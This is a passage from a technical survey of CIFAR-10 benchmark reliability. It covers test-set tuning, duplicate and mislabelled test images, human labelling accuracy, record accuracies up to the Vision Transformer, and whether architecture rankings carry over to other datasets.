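| ResNet-9 | 94.68% | 94.79% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.43% | 94.51% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.74% | 93.81% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.61% | 93.73% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| VGG-15 | 93.58% | 93.71% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
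| ResNet-32 | 93.10% | 93.25% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 92.34% | 92.52% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Tuning on test images raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, or about 9 to 20 images. For every architecture, the gain was smaller than the run-to-run spread. There was no gain in 116 of the 240 runs, almost always because both selection rules had picked the same network. The average ranking was identical under the two rules.

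The gain also disappeared on new images, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected networks on CIFAR-10.1, where those tuned on validation images averaged 86.16% and those tuned on test images averaged 86.12%. Selecting the networks by their CIFAR-10.1 scores instead gave 86.55%, but that advantage would presumably disappear on another set of images.

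The order was less stable within single runs. Switching from validation to test images reversed the order of 1.0 of the 28 pairs of architectures on average. But the order of 2.5 pairs differed on average between two runs that both used validation images, so switching to test images changed the ranking less than repeating the experiment did.

### Why the experiment could hardly change the order

Test tuning can make two architectures swap ranks only if the lower one gains more from it than the upper one, by at least the gap between them. The gains in the table differ by at most 0.10 points, and only one pair of neighbours, ResNet-44 and VGG-15, is closer than that. They are 0.03 points apart, but their gains are almost equal.

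Fregonara and colleagues tested whether tuning on the test set changes rankings. They tuned one architecture at a time on test images, while the others kept the scores they got from tuning on validation images. On CIFAR-10, only VGG-15 moved up, by one place. They conclude that the stable CIFAR-10 ranking is not evidence for or against their argument.

Their stronger evidence comes from four other tasks, a small artificial one based on MNIST and three on language. The same unfair advantage changed the rank of 17 of the 32 models on these tasks. When every model was tuned on test data, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks, one pair on each of two language tasks. The accuracy gap within each pair was much smaller than the variation between runs.

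Random search was also a weak way to exploit the test set, because it draws its 30 combinations without looking at earlier scores. The mild union bound for models chosen in advance therefore applies. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that manual tuning, or a search program that learns from each score, could overfit more. Both are closer to how researchers developed architectures on CIFAR-10, where each group started from the last winner. The experiment also tuned only the hyperparameters and seeds of eight existing architectures, so it did not measure any overfitting that occurred when their designers chose them.

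### Models a tenth of a point apart

A lead of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is 10 test images. None of the theoretical guarantees is nearly that precise, and the average gain from test tuning in the 2026 experiment was 0.12 points. If one group tunes on test images and another on validation images, that difference alone can account for the lead. Results tables often combine scores from many groups, and readers may be unable to tell which groups tuned on the test set.

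Even if every group tunes on test images, their architectures may not benefit equally. ResNet-20 gained 0.10 points more than ResNet-56, which would be enough to erase a lead of that size, although part of the difference may be chance. Groups that try more settings, or adjust them after each score, could gain even more.

To find out whether test tuning changes the ranking of closely matched architectures, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with such architectures and a search guided by earlier scores. They would also need more runs. With a run-to-run spread of 0.25 points, the difference between two 30-run averages has a margin of error of about ±0.13 points, and reducing that to ±0.1 takes about 50 runs of each architecture.

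## Duplicates, wrong labels and the end of useful accuracy gains (2018–2021)

A few dozen faulty test images can change a network's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as the difference between two good networks. One group searched the test set for photographs that also appear in the training set, and another searched it for wrong labels. The best accuracy rose from 98.5% in 2018 to 99.7% in 2020. By then, the best network made fewer errors than the test set had doubtful labels.

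### Near-duplicates

Comparing pixels misses some test images that nearly duplicate a training image, because two copies of a photograph can differ in colour, scale or position. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) therefore trained a small convolutional network on the training images and compared images using its final average-pooled features. Because the network had been trained on shifted and altered copies of images, these features tended to be nearly the same for different versions of a photograph.

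For each test image, they found the training image with the closest description. One person then went through the pairs, closest first, and sorted them into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same camera shot, processed differently), very similar images and different images. The person stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

The search found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, a total of 3.25% of the 10,000 test images. Most were near-duplicates, and none were exact. Recht and colleagues had put the share at about 8%, and the gap shows how much the count depends on how similar two images must be to be called duplicates. Frogs and automobiles had the most duplicates and cats the fewest. A 110-layer ResNet with a 5.3% error rate on the whole test set made no mistakes on the images with a duplicate in the training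 set.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicate test images with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, kept the rest, and called the result ciFAIR. They followed the original labelling instructions and compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10. Then they trained six architectures, including ResNeXt, a residual network whose blocks have many parallel branches, and tested them on both versions.

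| Architecture | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ciFAIR | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 11 layers | 5.91% | 6.43% | 0.52 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 5.26% | 5.77% | 0.51 |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% | 0.30 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% | 0.36 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 0.42 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56% | 3.95% | 0.39 |

Only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped ranks. They were one image apart on the old test set and five apart on the new one.

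Memorised duplicates explain less than half of the rise in errors on ciFAIR. The ResNet misclassified 526 of the original images, or about 5.4% of those without duplicates. If the 325 replacements had been as easy as the rest, it would have got about 18 of them wrong. Its errors rose by 51, so its error rate on the replacements was close to 16%. Recht and colleagues measured a similar rate, 14.8%, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.1, whose images also came from those the original students had left in the collection. Most of the rise on ciFAIR, like the larger drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, therefore probably occurred because the new images are harder.

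The ranking of the six networks was stable, but Barz and Denzler point out that all six are large enough to memorise the whole training set and so benefit from duplicates. A smaller network that generalises equally well but memorises less would have scored slightly worse on the original test set, and its designers might never have published it.

### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten well-known test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so a program first picked out the suspicious ones. For CIFAR-10 it worked like this:

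1. Train a VGG network on the training images. Then train it further on part of the test set and let it predict the rest, rotating the parts so that every test image gets its probabilities from a network that has not seen its label.
2. For each class, take the images that carry its label and average the probabilities the network gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an image as probably mislabelled if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold.
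4. Estimate the number of wrong labels from these counts, and flag that many images, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability compared with the best alternative.

The program flagged 275 images. Five paid online workers then compared each one with clear examples of the two candidate classes and chose the official label, the network's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it. By that rule, 54 of the 275 labels were errors, which is 0.54% of the test set.

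Of the 54 images, a majority chose the network's label over the original on 18 and saw neither class on 4. The other 32 had no majority for any answer, so their labels are better described as doubtful than wrong.

Nobody checked the 9,725 images that the program did not flag. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to examine a sample of the unflagged images, and 16% had label problems. That raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from about 6% to about 20%. CIFAR-10's labels went through a stricter selection, but its estimated error rate of 0.54% is also a minimum.

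Removing or correcting the bad labels left the overall ranking of models unchanged. The order looked very different on the 18 correctable images alone. Northcutt and colleagues tested 13 CIFAR-10 models on them, first by the official labels and then by the corrected ones:

| Model | Matches the official (wrong) label | Rank | Matches the corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 10 of 18 | 1 | 7 of 18 | 10 |
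| VGG, 19 layers | 9 of 18 | 2 | 7 of 18 | 11 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 8 of 18 | 4 | 10 of 18 | 2 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 5 of 18 | 11 | 12 of 18 | 1 |

The reversal is partly built into the comparison, because a model that predicts an image's incorrect official label cannot also predict the correct one. The counts are also small, with the 11-layer VGG beating the 19-layer one by only five images. Even if the smaller network correctly classified every image the larger one did, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

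ImageNet provides better evidence because it has 1,428 images whose wrong labels could be corrected. The large NASNet matched the wrong label on 19.6% of them, and the small ResNet-18 on only 6.5%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training set, or that researchers may have kept designs that scored better by reproducing those mistakes. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

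On CIFAR-10 itself, wrong labels have too small an effect to reorder models that differ by whole points. The 11-layer VGG would overtake the 19-layer one only if the share of correctable labels rose by about five percentage points from its current 0.18%. That share is 18 images, which could still reorder models a tenth of a point apart, since a gap that size is only 10 images.

### How accurately people label the images

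Estimates of human accuracy on CIFAR-10 range from about 82% to 95%. They all measure agreement with the official labels, but under very different conditions.

| Study | People | Images per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2011 | 1 | 400 | 94% |
| Ho-Phuoc, 2018 | 60 students | 1,000 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10H, 2019 | about 2,570 online workers | 200 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10N, 2021 | 747 online workers | about 200 on average | about 82% |

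Karpathy's figure, from *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, is based on one person labelling 400 images, which leaves a sampling margin of about ±2.3 points. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Ho-Phuoc (2018) had six students label each image in the test set. The students had no time limit for studying the training images or for labelling. The best students from each of the ten groups averaged 95.8%.

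CIFAR-10H contains 511,400 human labels for the test images, about 51 for each. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected them so that researchers could train and evaluate networks on the full spread of human labels. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, describe the procedure in more detail. Workers saw each image enlarged to 160×160 pixels. They had to get 75% right in practice rounds before starting, and every 20 trials they were shown an obvious image to check their attention. Individual workers' accuracy still ranged from 71% to 100%.

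CIFAR-10N had far less quality control. Wei, Zhu and colleagues wanted labels with realistic mistakes for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), so they had three workers label each of the 50,000 training images. They paid three cents for ten images, set a two-minute limit, gave a bonus to workers who labeled many images, and rejected only people who answered in obvious patterns. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and taking the majority of the three cut that to 9%.

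The images cannot explain most of this gap. Wei and colleagues divided the training set into ten batches at random, so the batches should have been about equally hard, but the share of wrong labels averaged 13% in one batch and 25% in another. Measured "human accuracy" evidently varies by more than a few points depending on who labels the images and how carefully.

A majority vote also matches the official labels more often than the average person does. In Ho-Phuoc's data, at least four of the six students chose the official label on 95.7% of the images, while the average student chose it on 93.9%. CIFAR-10H has 51 answers per image, so its majority votes should be better still, but they do not always match the official labels. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports that these votes sort the images into classes of 981 to 1,015 instead of exactly 1,000. At least 19 images from the smallest class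 must therefore have received a majority label that differs from the official one.

The original labellers also had an easier task, since each checked pictures for a single known class. Confirming that a brown smudge is a deer is easier than picking "deer" from a list of ten, which helps to explain how a label can be right even when many people get the picture wrong. On the hardest pictures in Ho-Phuoc's study, including 29 that none of the six students got right, the students mostly confused similar animals, such as cats with dogs or deer with horses.

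Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that the CIFAR-10H workers were unanimous on only 35.7% of the test images, while eight networks agreed with each other on 83.5%. The human figure exaggerates how many images are ambiguous, because one careless click among 51 breaks unanimity. Battleday and colleagues measured how widely the answers were spread and found strong agreement on about 8,800 images, moderate disagreement on about 1,000 and serious disagreement on about 200.

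A network with 50 errors must match the official label on at least 150 of those 200. It can do this because it has trained on 50,000 pictures labelled under the same rules, and can learn the labellers' habits as well as finer visual cues than people notice. Human accuracy therefore doesn't limit a network's score. Ho-Phuoc's best network, a Wide ResNet trained with Cutout, had already reached 97.0% in 2018.

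### The record from AutoAugment to the Vision Transformer

In May 2018 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google lowered the record error from 2.1% to 1.5% with AutoAugment. They used a controller like the one in Zoph and Le's architecture search to design data augmentation policies. Each policy was a set of paired operations, such as rotating an image and then changing its contrast, with a probability and a strength for each operation. The controller's reward was the validation accuracy of a small network trained with the policy on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images.

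The record-setting network was a PyramidNet trained with ShakeDrop, a method that randomly disturbs the network's residual blocks. Its error was 2.7% with ordinary augmentation, 2.3% with Cutout and 1.5% with AutoAugment. The architecture stayed the same, so the 1.2-point gain came from the training recipe.

The next records came from networks first trained on other images. Later in 2018 Yanping Huang and colleagues introduced GPipe, a system for spreading one large network over several chips. They used it to train a 557-million-weight version of AmoebaNet on ImageNet, then trained the network further on CIFAR-10, where it reached 99.0% accuracy.

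Big Transfer, or BiT, followed in December 2019. Alexander Kolesnikov, Lucas Beyer and colleagues pretrained a ResNet with 152 layers, each four times the usual width, on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. The model reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further training on that dataset.

In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much like words in a language model, instead of using a stack of sliding filters. In every layer, each patch can draw on information from all the others. The largest version, also pretrained on JFT-300M, reached 99.50% accuracy. It classified 13 more test images correctly than BiT, but the more important advance was that pretraining took about a quarter as much computation.

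In the same month, Pierre Foret and colleagues reported a higher score with a new training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). An EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and JFT images reached 99.70% with it. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the training error, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions whose training error stays low when the weights change a little.

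| Date | Model | Outside images | Accuracy | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | none | 98.5% | 148 |
| November 2018 | AmoebaNet with GPipe | 1.3 million | 99.0% | 100 |
| December 2019 | BiT | 300 million | 99.37% | 63 |
| October 2020 | EfficientNet with SAM | about 300 million | 99.70% | 30 |
| October 2020 | Vision Transformer | 300 million | 99.50% | 50 |

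Later models have mostly matched these scores with less effort. In 2023, Meta's DINOv2 reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 with its pretrained network unchanged and only a linear classifier trained on the network's outputs.

### What pretraining changed

Until 2018 nearly all the networks in a CIFAR-10 results table had learned from the same 50,000 images. Their scores reflected architecture and training recipe, which were hard enough to separate. Pretraining added the choice of outside images and the amount of computing power spent on them. The BiT and ViT papers each trained the same architectures on three collections of different sizes, so their CIFAR-10 scores give an idea of how much this matters:

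| Pretraining images | BiT's ResNet | ViT, base size | ViT, large size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 97.51% | 98.13% | 97.86% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 98.91% | 98.95% | 99.16% |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | 99.37% | 99.00% | 99.38% |

Pretraining the same BiT architecture on more images cut its errors from 249 to 63. Few changes of architecture since ResNet had done as much. When pretrained only on ImageNet, BiT did worse than PyramidNet with AutoAugment, a much smaller network that used no outside images.

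The pretraining set can also change which architecture looks better. The smaller Vision Transformer classified 27 more test images correctly than the larger one after pretraining on ImageNet, but 38 fewer after pretraining on JFT-300M. The larger network needs more data to benefit from its size, so a comparison of the two on CIFAR-10 is meaningful only if it names the pretraining data.

Models pretrained on other data needed very little of CIFAR-10's own training set. BiT, pretrained on Google's JFT-300M dataset, reached 97.0% after being fine-tuned on ten labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, 100 in all. Such a score mainly measures how well features learned from other data distinguish CIFAR-10's ten classes. Comparisons between these models can still be fair if they have the same pretraining, but researchers outside Google could not reproduce the leading results because Google has not released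 JFT-300M.

Training on outside images also raises the problem of duplicates again, since a web collection of 300 million pictures may well contain some of CIFAR-10's test photographs. Before training BiT, Kolesnikov and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their test images from JFT-300M and saw little difference in the results. They removed fewer than 50,000 pictures across all their test datasets. The ViT group also removed near-duplicates before training. Leaked test images are therefore unlikely to explain these two records.

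### Fifty errors against sixty

Two models that score 99.5% and 99.4% make 50 and 60 errors on the 10,000 test images. By the sampling formula, the margin for a score of 99.5% is about ±14 images, so the two scores alone cannot show which model is better. A paired test, which counts only the images that exactly one of the two models misclassifies, can detect smaller differences.

Let b be the number of images that only the weaker model misclassifies, and c the number that only the stronger one does. If the models were equally good, each of these b + c images would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the difference with its standard error:

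z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The result depends entirely on how far the errors overlap:

- All 50 errors of the better model are among the 60 of the other. Then b is 10 and c is 0, which is like ten tosses that all come up heads. The probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.
- The models share only 20 errors. Then b is 40 and c is 30, z is 10/√70 = 1.2, and the probability is about 0.23. An exact calculation gives 0.28.

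The table shows 99.5% and 99.4% in both cases. The lead is very unlikely to be luck in the first case, but it could easily be luck in the second. A ten-image lead is significant at the usual 5% level under the exact test only if the models share at least 45 of the better model's 50 errors.

Real networks probably overlap less than that. The DARTS networks that Mania and colleagues compared shared about 60% of their errors. At that rate, the models here would have 33 errors in common, b would be 27, c would be 17, and the probability would be about 0.13. The overlap may be greater near the ceiling, where more of the remaining errors come from wrong labels that count against every model. Results tables give only the totals, but authors could settle the question by publishing their models' answers for each test image.

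A low probability means only that one model is better at predicting the official labels, which at this level can differ from being better at recognising objects. The two models in the first case differ on just ten images, all of which could be among the 54 whose labels Northcutt and colleagues confirmed as wrong or doubtful. The test also compares two particular trained models, so it ignores how much accuracy varies with the random seed. For both BiT and the largest Vision Transformer, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, or six images, across repeated runs of the final training on CIFAR-10.

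### Saturation with and without outside data

A classifier that always named the object correctly would score at most 99.78%, because it would be marked wrong on the 18 images whose labels need correcting and the 4 that show neither candidate class. If the official label were also wrong on all 32 images that divided the workers, its score would fall to 99.46%. Unflagged label errors could lower both figures. The scores of 99.50% and 99.70% from 2020 are already within this range.

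At 99.70% a model makes 30 errors, so it must agree with the official label on at least 24 of the 54 images where most workers did not. Some of those labels may be correct, and the model may have detected something that five hurried workers missed. But beyond this point a higher score is as likely to come from predicting the labellers' mistakes as from better vision. Kolesnikov and colleagues anticipated this when they printed every test image that BiT got wrong, with the verdicts of five human raters. The raters agreed with BiT rather than the label on some of these images, and the paper concludes that standard vision benchmarks were approaching saturation.

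Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone have not reached this ceiling. After AutoAugment's 1.48%, the 2019 method Adversarial AutoAugment had a reported error of 1.36%, and SAM reached about 1.4% without outside images. An error rate of 1.4% means around 140 errors, well over twice the number of labels known to be wrong or doubtful.

Many of these errors are probably genuine failures. Ho-Phuoc's Wide ResNet made about 300 errors, more than a third of them on images that all six students had recognised. A better network trained from scratch could still classify such images correctly.

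The leading results without outside data are nevertheless too close together to rank. The error rates of 1.48% and 1.36% differ by 12 test images, and if the two networks shared 60% of their errors, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Even a real gap would not be evidence about architecture, because all three results come from a PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and differ only in the training recipe. To beat such a network by more than sampling error, a new architecture would have to gain a little over 0.2 percentage points under the same recipe.

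## Studies in which CIFAR-10 rankings carry over to other image datasets (2017–2026)

The replacement test sets for CIFAR-10 came from the same collection of tiny images as the original, so they could not show whether architectures were specialized to the dataset. To test for that, researchers have to train the same architectures on other kinds of images and compare the rankings. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2026. They mostly found that the rankings agreed when the architectures differed widely in quality, but agreed less among the best ones.

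### Cells moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Architecture search on ImageNet was too expensive in 2017, so Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for a good cell, the small module that repeats throughout a network. They then built larger networks for ImageNet from the same cell. The connections and operations inside the cell stayed the same, but much of the rest changed:

- The ImageNet pictures were up to 331×331 pixels, so the network needed more of the cells that shrink the image grid.
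- Zoph and colleagues chose new numbers of cells and filters. The largest ImageNet network had 88.9 million weights, compared with 27.6 million for the largest one on CIFAR-10.
- The training recipe had a different optimizer and learning-rate schedule.
- Training started from random weights, so the network kept nothing it had learned from CIFAR-10's images.

The largest network, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 points higher than the best published hand-designed network, and used about a quarter less computation per image. A small version reached 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the best hand-designed network that used a similar amount of computation.

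Part of NASNet-A's lead on ImageNet came from the training recipe. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) retrained 16 well-known networks on ImageNet under one plain recipe. The large NASNet-A's published lead over Inception-ResNet v2, a hand-designed network, was 2.6 points. It fell to 0.5 points under the plain recipe, and was 1.1 points when each network's usual measures against overfitting were restored. The small NASNet-A's lead over MobileNet, a hand-designed network for phones, shrank from 3.4 points to 1.2. The cell found on CIFAR-10 was still better in both comparisons.

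The best cell's success on ImageNet is also weak evidence that the whole CIFAR-10 ranking carries over. The search trained 20,000 networks briefly and the best 250 fully, but Zoph and colleagues reported ImageNet results only for the cells from their three best searches. A cell that came 200th on CIFAR-10 might have done just as well on ImageNet. Of the three reported cells, NASNet-A was best on both datasets, but the other two swapped places. NASNet-C had a lower error than NASNet-B on CIFAR-10 (3.59% against 3.73%) and a higher error on ImageNet (27.5% against 27.2%).

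*DARTS* (2018) also chose a cell on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ImageNet, and many later search papers copied its settings. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) used a version in which the ImageNet network has three ordinary convolutional layers, then 12 cells that keep the size of the image grid and two that halve its height and width. The network trains for 250 epochs on 224×224 images. *iDARTS* (2021) also describes a limit of 600 million multiply-add operations per image, so the networks need similar amounts of computation.

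Cells from different papers can be compared because they share this set-up. The table includes P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, two later refinements of DARTS. It takes their CIFAR-10 results from *D-DARTS* (2021) and the ImageNet results for all three DARTS methods from *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020).

| Cell | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS | 2.50% | 24.4% |
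| PC-DARTS | 2.57% | 25.1% |
| NASNet-A, small | 2.65% | 26.0% |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 26.7% |

The four cells rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Four cells have 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because cells next to each other in the ranking differ by only 7 to 11 test images on CIFAR-10, and their designers used different training recipes. Researchers are also more likely to publish a cell if it did well on ImageNet.

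*ASAP* (2019) compared its own cell, found on CIFAR-10, with the best published cells from other groups. It trained all of them with the DARTS code and identical settings on five more datasets, including CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The ASAP cell beat all the others on four of the five. Because the training was identical, this is better evidence than a comparison of published scores, although the authors were testing their own method and, again, only cells that had already done well on CIFAR-10.

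Choosing a cell on small images may still reduce accuracy somewhat. In *D-DARTS*, a cell found directly on ImageNet scored about 0.5 points higher there than one found on CIFAR-100. *Stretchable Cells Help DARTS Search Better* (2020) also reports higher accuracy for a cell found with 3% of ImageNet's training images than for one found on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 but not necessarily a better substitute for ImageNet. According to *BNAS* (2020), P-DARTS had an ImageNet error of 24.7% when it searched on CIFAR-100 and 24.4% when it searched on CIFAR-10.

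### 15,625 architectures on three datasets

A proper test of a ranking has to include architectures that perform poorly. For NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang trained every architecture in a small search space on three datasets. The architectures differ only in the design of their cell, a block that is repeated through the network. Each cell has four nodes, which hold the intermediate results, and six connections between them. Each connection has one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a plain copy of the input, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. The rest of the network is fixed, with three stacks of five cells and a residual block between consecutive stacks.

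The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains 120 of ImageNet's classes with images shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Every network trained for 200 epochs with the same optimizer, learning rates and batch size, and only the size of the random crops changed between datasets. Differences in training recipe therefore cannot explain the results, although a single recipe may suit some cells better than others.

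Dong and Yang found a "generally consistent ranking" across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, but the correlation fell dramatically when they compared only the best architectures. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023), which analyzes the same networks, also reports high correlations between all three datasets. The correlation is highest between the two CIFAR sets and lower for the pairs that include ImageNet16-120.

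Some of that fall is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose accuracies on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and someone keeps only the architectures that did best on the first dataset. If their accuracies on that dataset have u times the original standard deviation, the correlation among them is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Among the top 20% of architectures, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 0.47 times that of the full set, so a correlation of 0.9 drops to 0.69. Among the top 1%, it drops to 0.54. The relation between the datasets is the same for the full set and both subsets, but the selected architectures differ less from one another, so the same scatter changes their order more.

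The full set of architectures also includes some very bad ones, such as a cell that only copies its input, with no convolutions or pooling. That cell reached 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while most searches found cells above 93%. It would rank near the bottom on any image dataset. A high correlation over all 15,625 architectures therefore partly measures how well CIFAR-10 accuracy identifies designs that hardly work.

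Dong and Yang also ran ten search methods on CIFAR-10 and looked up how the chosen cells did on all three datasets. The table lists some of the results, averaged over 500 runs for the first three methods and three runs for the last two.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell for each dataset | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
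| Chosen by evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Chosen by reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Chosen by random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Chosen by random search, shared weights | 84.07% | 52.31% | 26.28% |
| Chosen by DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |

Apart from ties, the ten methods finished in the same order on all three datasets. Small differences carried over too. Evolution led random search by 0.22 points on CIFAR-10, 0.80 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on ImageNet16-120. With 500 runs of each method, these leads are far too large to be due to chance. Neither method used images from the other two datasets, so choosing cells more effectively on CIFAR-10 also produced better cells for other images.

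This holds for averages but much less for single cells. On ImageNet16-120, the accuracy of cells found by evolution had a standard deviation of 1.03 points, compared with 1.25 points for cells found by random search. If both accuracies follow normal distributions, one run of evolution would beat one run of random search only about 73% of the time.

An architecture near the top on CIFAR-10 can lose its lead on other datasets, as ResNet did. On CIFAR-10, ResNet was more accurate than the average choice of every search method and had the highest accuracy of any architecture with the same number of weights. A researcher who used only CIFAR-10 would therefore have had no reason to replace it. On the other two datasets, the best architecture of that size was about one percentage point more accurate than ResNet, and at least three search methods did better on average.

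Good cells also score close together on CIFAR-10, where ResNet was 0.40 points behind the best cell. It was 2.65 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 3.68 behind on ImageNet16-120.

An architecture found on CIFAR can do about as well on another dataset as one found by searching on that dataset directly. *HEP-NAS* (2024) reports an average test accuracy of 46.51% on ImageNet16-120 for cells that its method found on the CIFAR datasets, and 46.34% for cells that it found on ImageNet16-120 itself. The difference is about five of the 3,000 test images.

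NAS-Bench-201 is still used, for example in *CoRA-NAS* (2026), but its three datasets are quite similar, since all consist of tiny photographs sorted by the object they show. *NAS-Bench-360* (2021) confirms that the rankings agree on image classification but reports that they are uncorrelated on a more varied set of tasks.

### The limit set by noise

Rankings on two datasets can agree only to the extent that each ranking is repeatable when the architectures are retrained. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured this repeatability for the architectures in NAS-Bench-201, which had been trained several times with different random seeds. It ranked the top 20% by average accuracy, then again by the accuracy of one randomly chosen run per architecture.

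Kendall's tau between the ranking from a single run and the ranking from the average over runs was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on ImageNet16-120. A tau of 0.77 means that about 88% of pairs were in the same order. These values somewhat overstate how well two separate single runs would agree, because the average includes the run it is compared with.

If single runs on one dataset reverse more than a tenth of the pairs, single runs on two datasets will disagree at least as often, even if the true order is identical on both. A low correlation among the best architectures could therefore come from variation between runs or from specialization to CIFAR-10, and only averages over several runs can separate the two explanations.

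More runs do not remove the effect of chance in the choice of test images. Dong and Yang tested on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 3,000 from ImageNet16-120. At 45% accuracy on 3,000 images, the margin of error for a single score is about ±1.8 points. The margin for a difference between similar networks is smaller, but chance could still change the order of cells whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

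NATS-Bench has a second search space, in which every network has the same cell and only the number of filters varies. Each of five layers has one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 filters, which makes 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. Here the rankings on the three datasets were "quite different", and Dong and colleagues conclude that the best sizes depend on the dataset. Consistent with this, Zoph and colleagues kept the cell's wiring but chose the number of filters again when they moved NASNet to ImageNet. The favourable results from NAS-Bench-201 are therefore evidence about the choice and arrangement of operations, but not about layer widths.

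### Sixteen ImageNet networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether networks that do well on ImageNet also do well on other datasets. They evaluated 16 networks on 12 image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of photographs of food, birds, cars, aircraft, flowers and textures. They resized every image to each network's ImageNet input size, which enlarged CIFAR-10's images from 32 pixels across to between 224 and 331.

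To average over easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy p to log odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%, because it halves the errors. They then computed the correlation r between a network's log odds on ImageNet and its average log odds on the 12 other datasets, for three ways of using the network:

| How they used the network | r | Spearman's rho |
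|---|---|---|
| Kept the weights from ImageNet, trained only a new final classifier | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Started from the weights from ImageNet, trained the whole network further | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained the architecture from scratch on each dataset | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The first two results reflect both the quality of an architecture and that of the features it learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Only the third isolates the architecture, and its correlation was much weaker. If the 16 networks are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.82.

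The correlation was much stronger on larger datasets. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, r was 0.29, which is not significantly different from zero. On the five larger ones, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was 0.86, with an interval of about 0.64 to 0.95. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) describe Kornblith and colleagues' correlation for CIFAR-10 alone as similarly strong.

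For each network and dataset in this experiment, Kornblith and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates and weight penalties and chose the best combination on validation images. Their first experiments with fixed features used publicly available versions of the networks, whose creators had taken different measures against overfitting, and r was only 0.37. When they retrained all 16 networks in the same way, r rose to 0.99. A ranking can therefore appear not to carry over because the training recipes differ, even when the architectures are the same.

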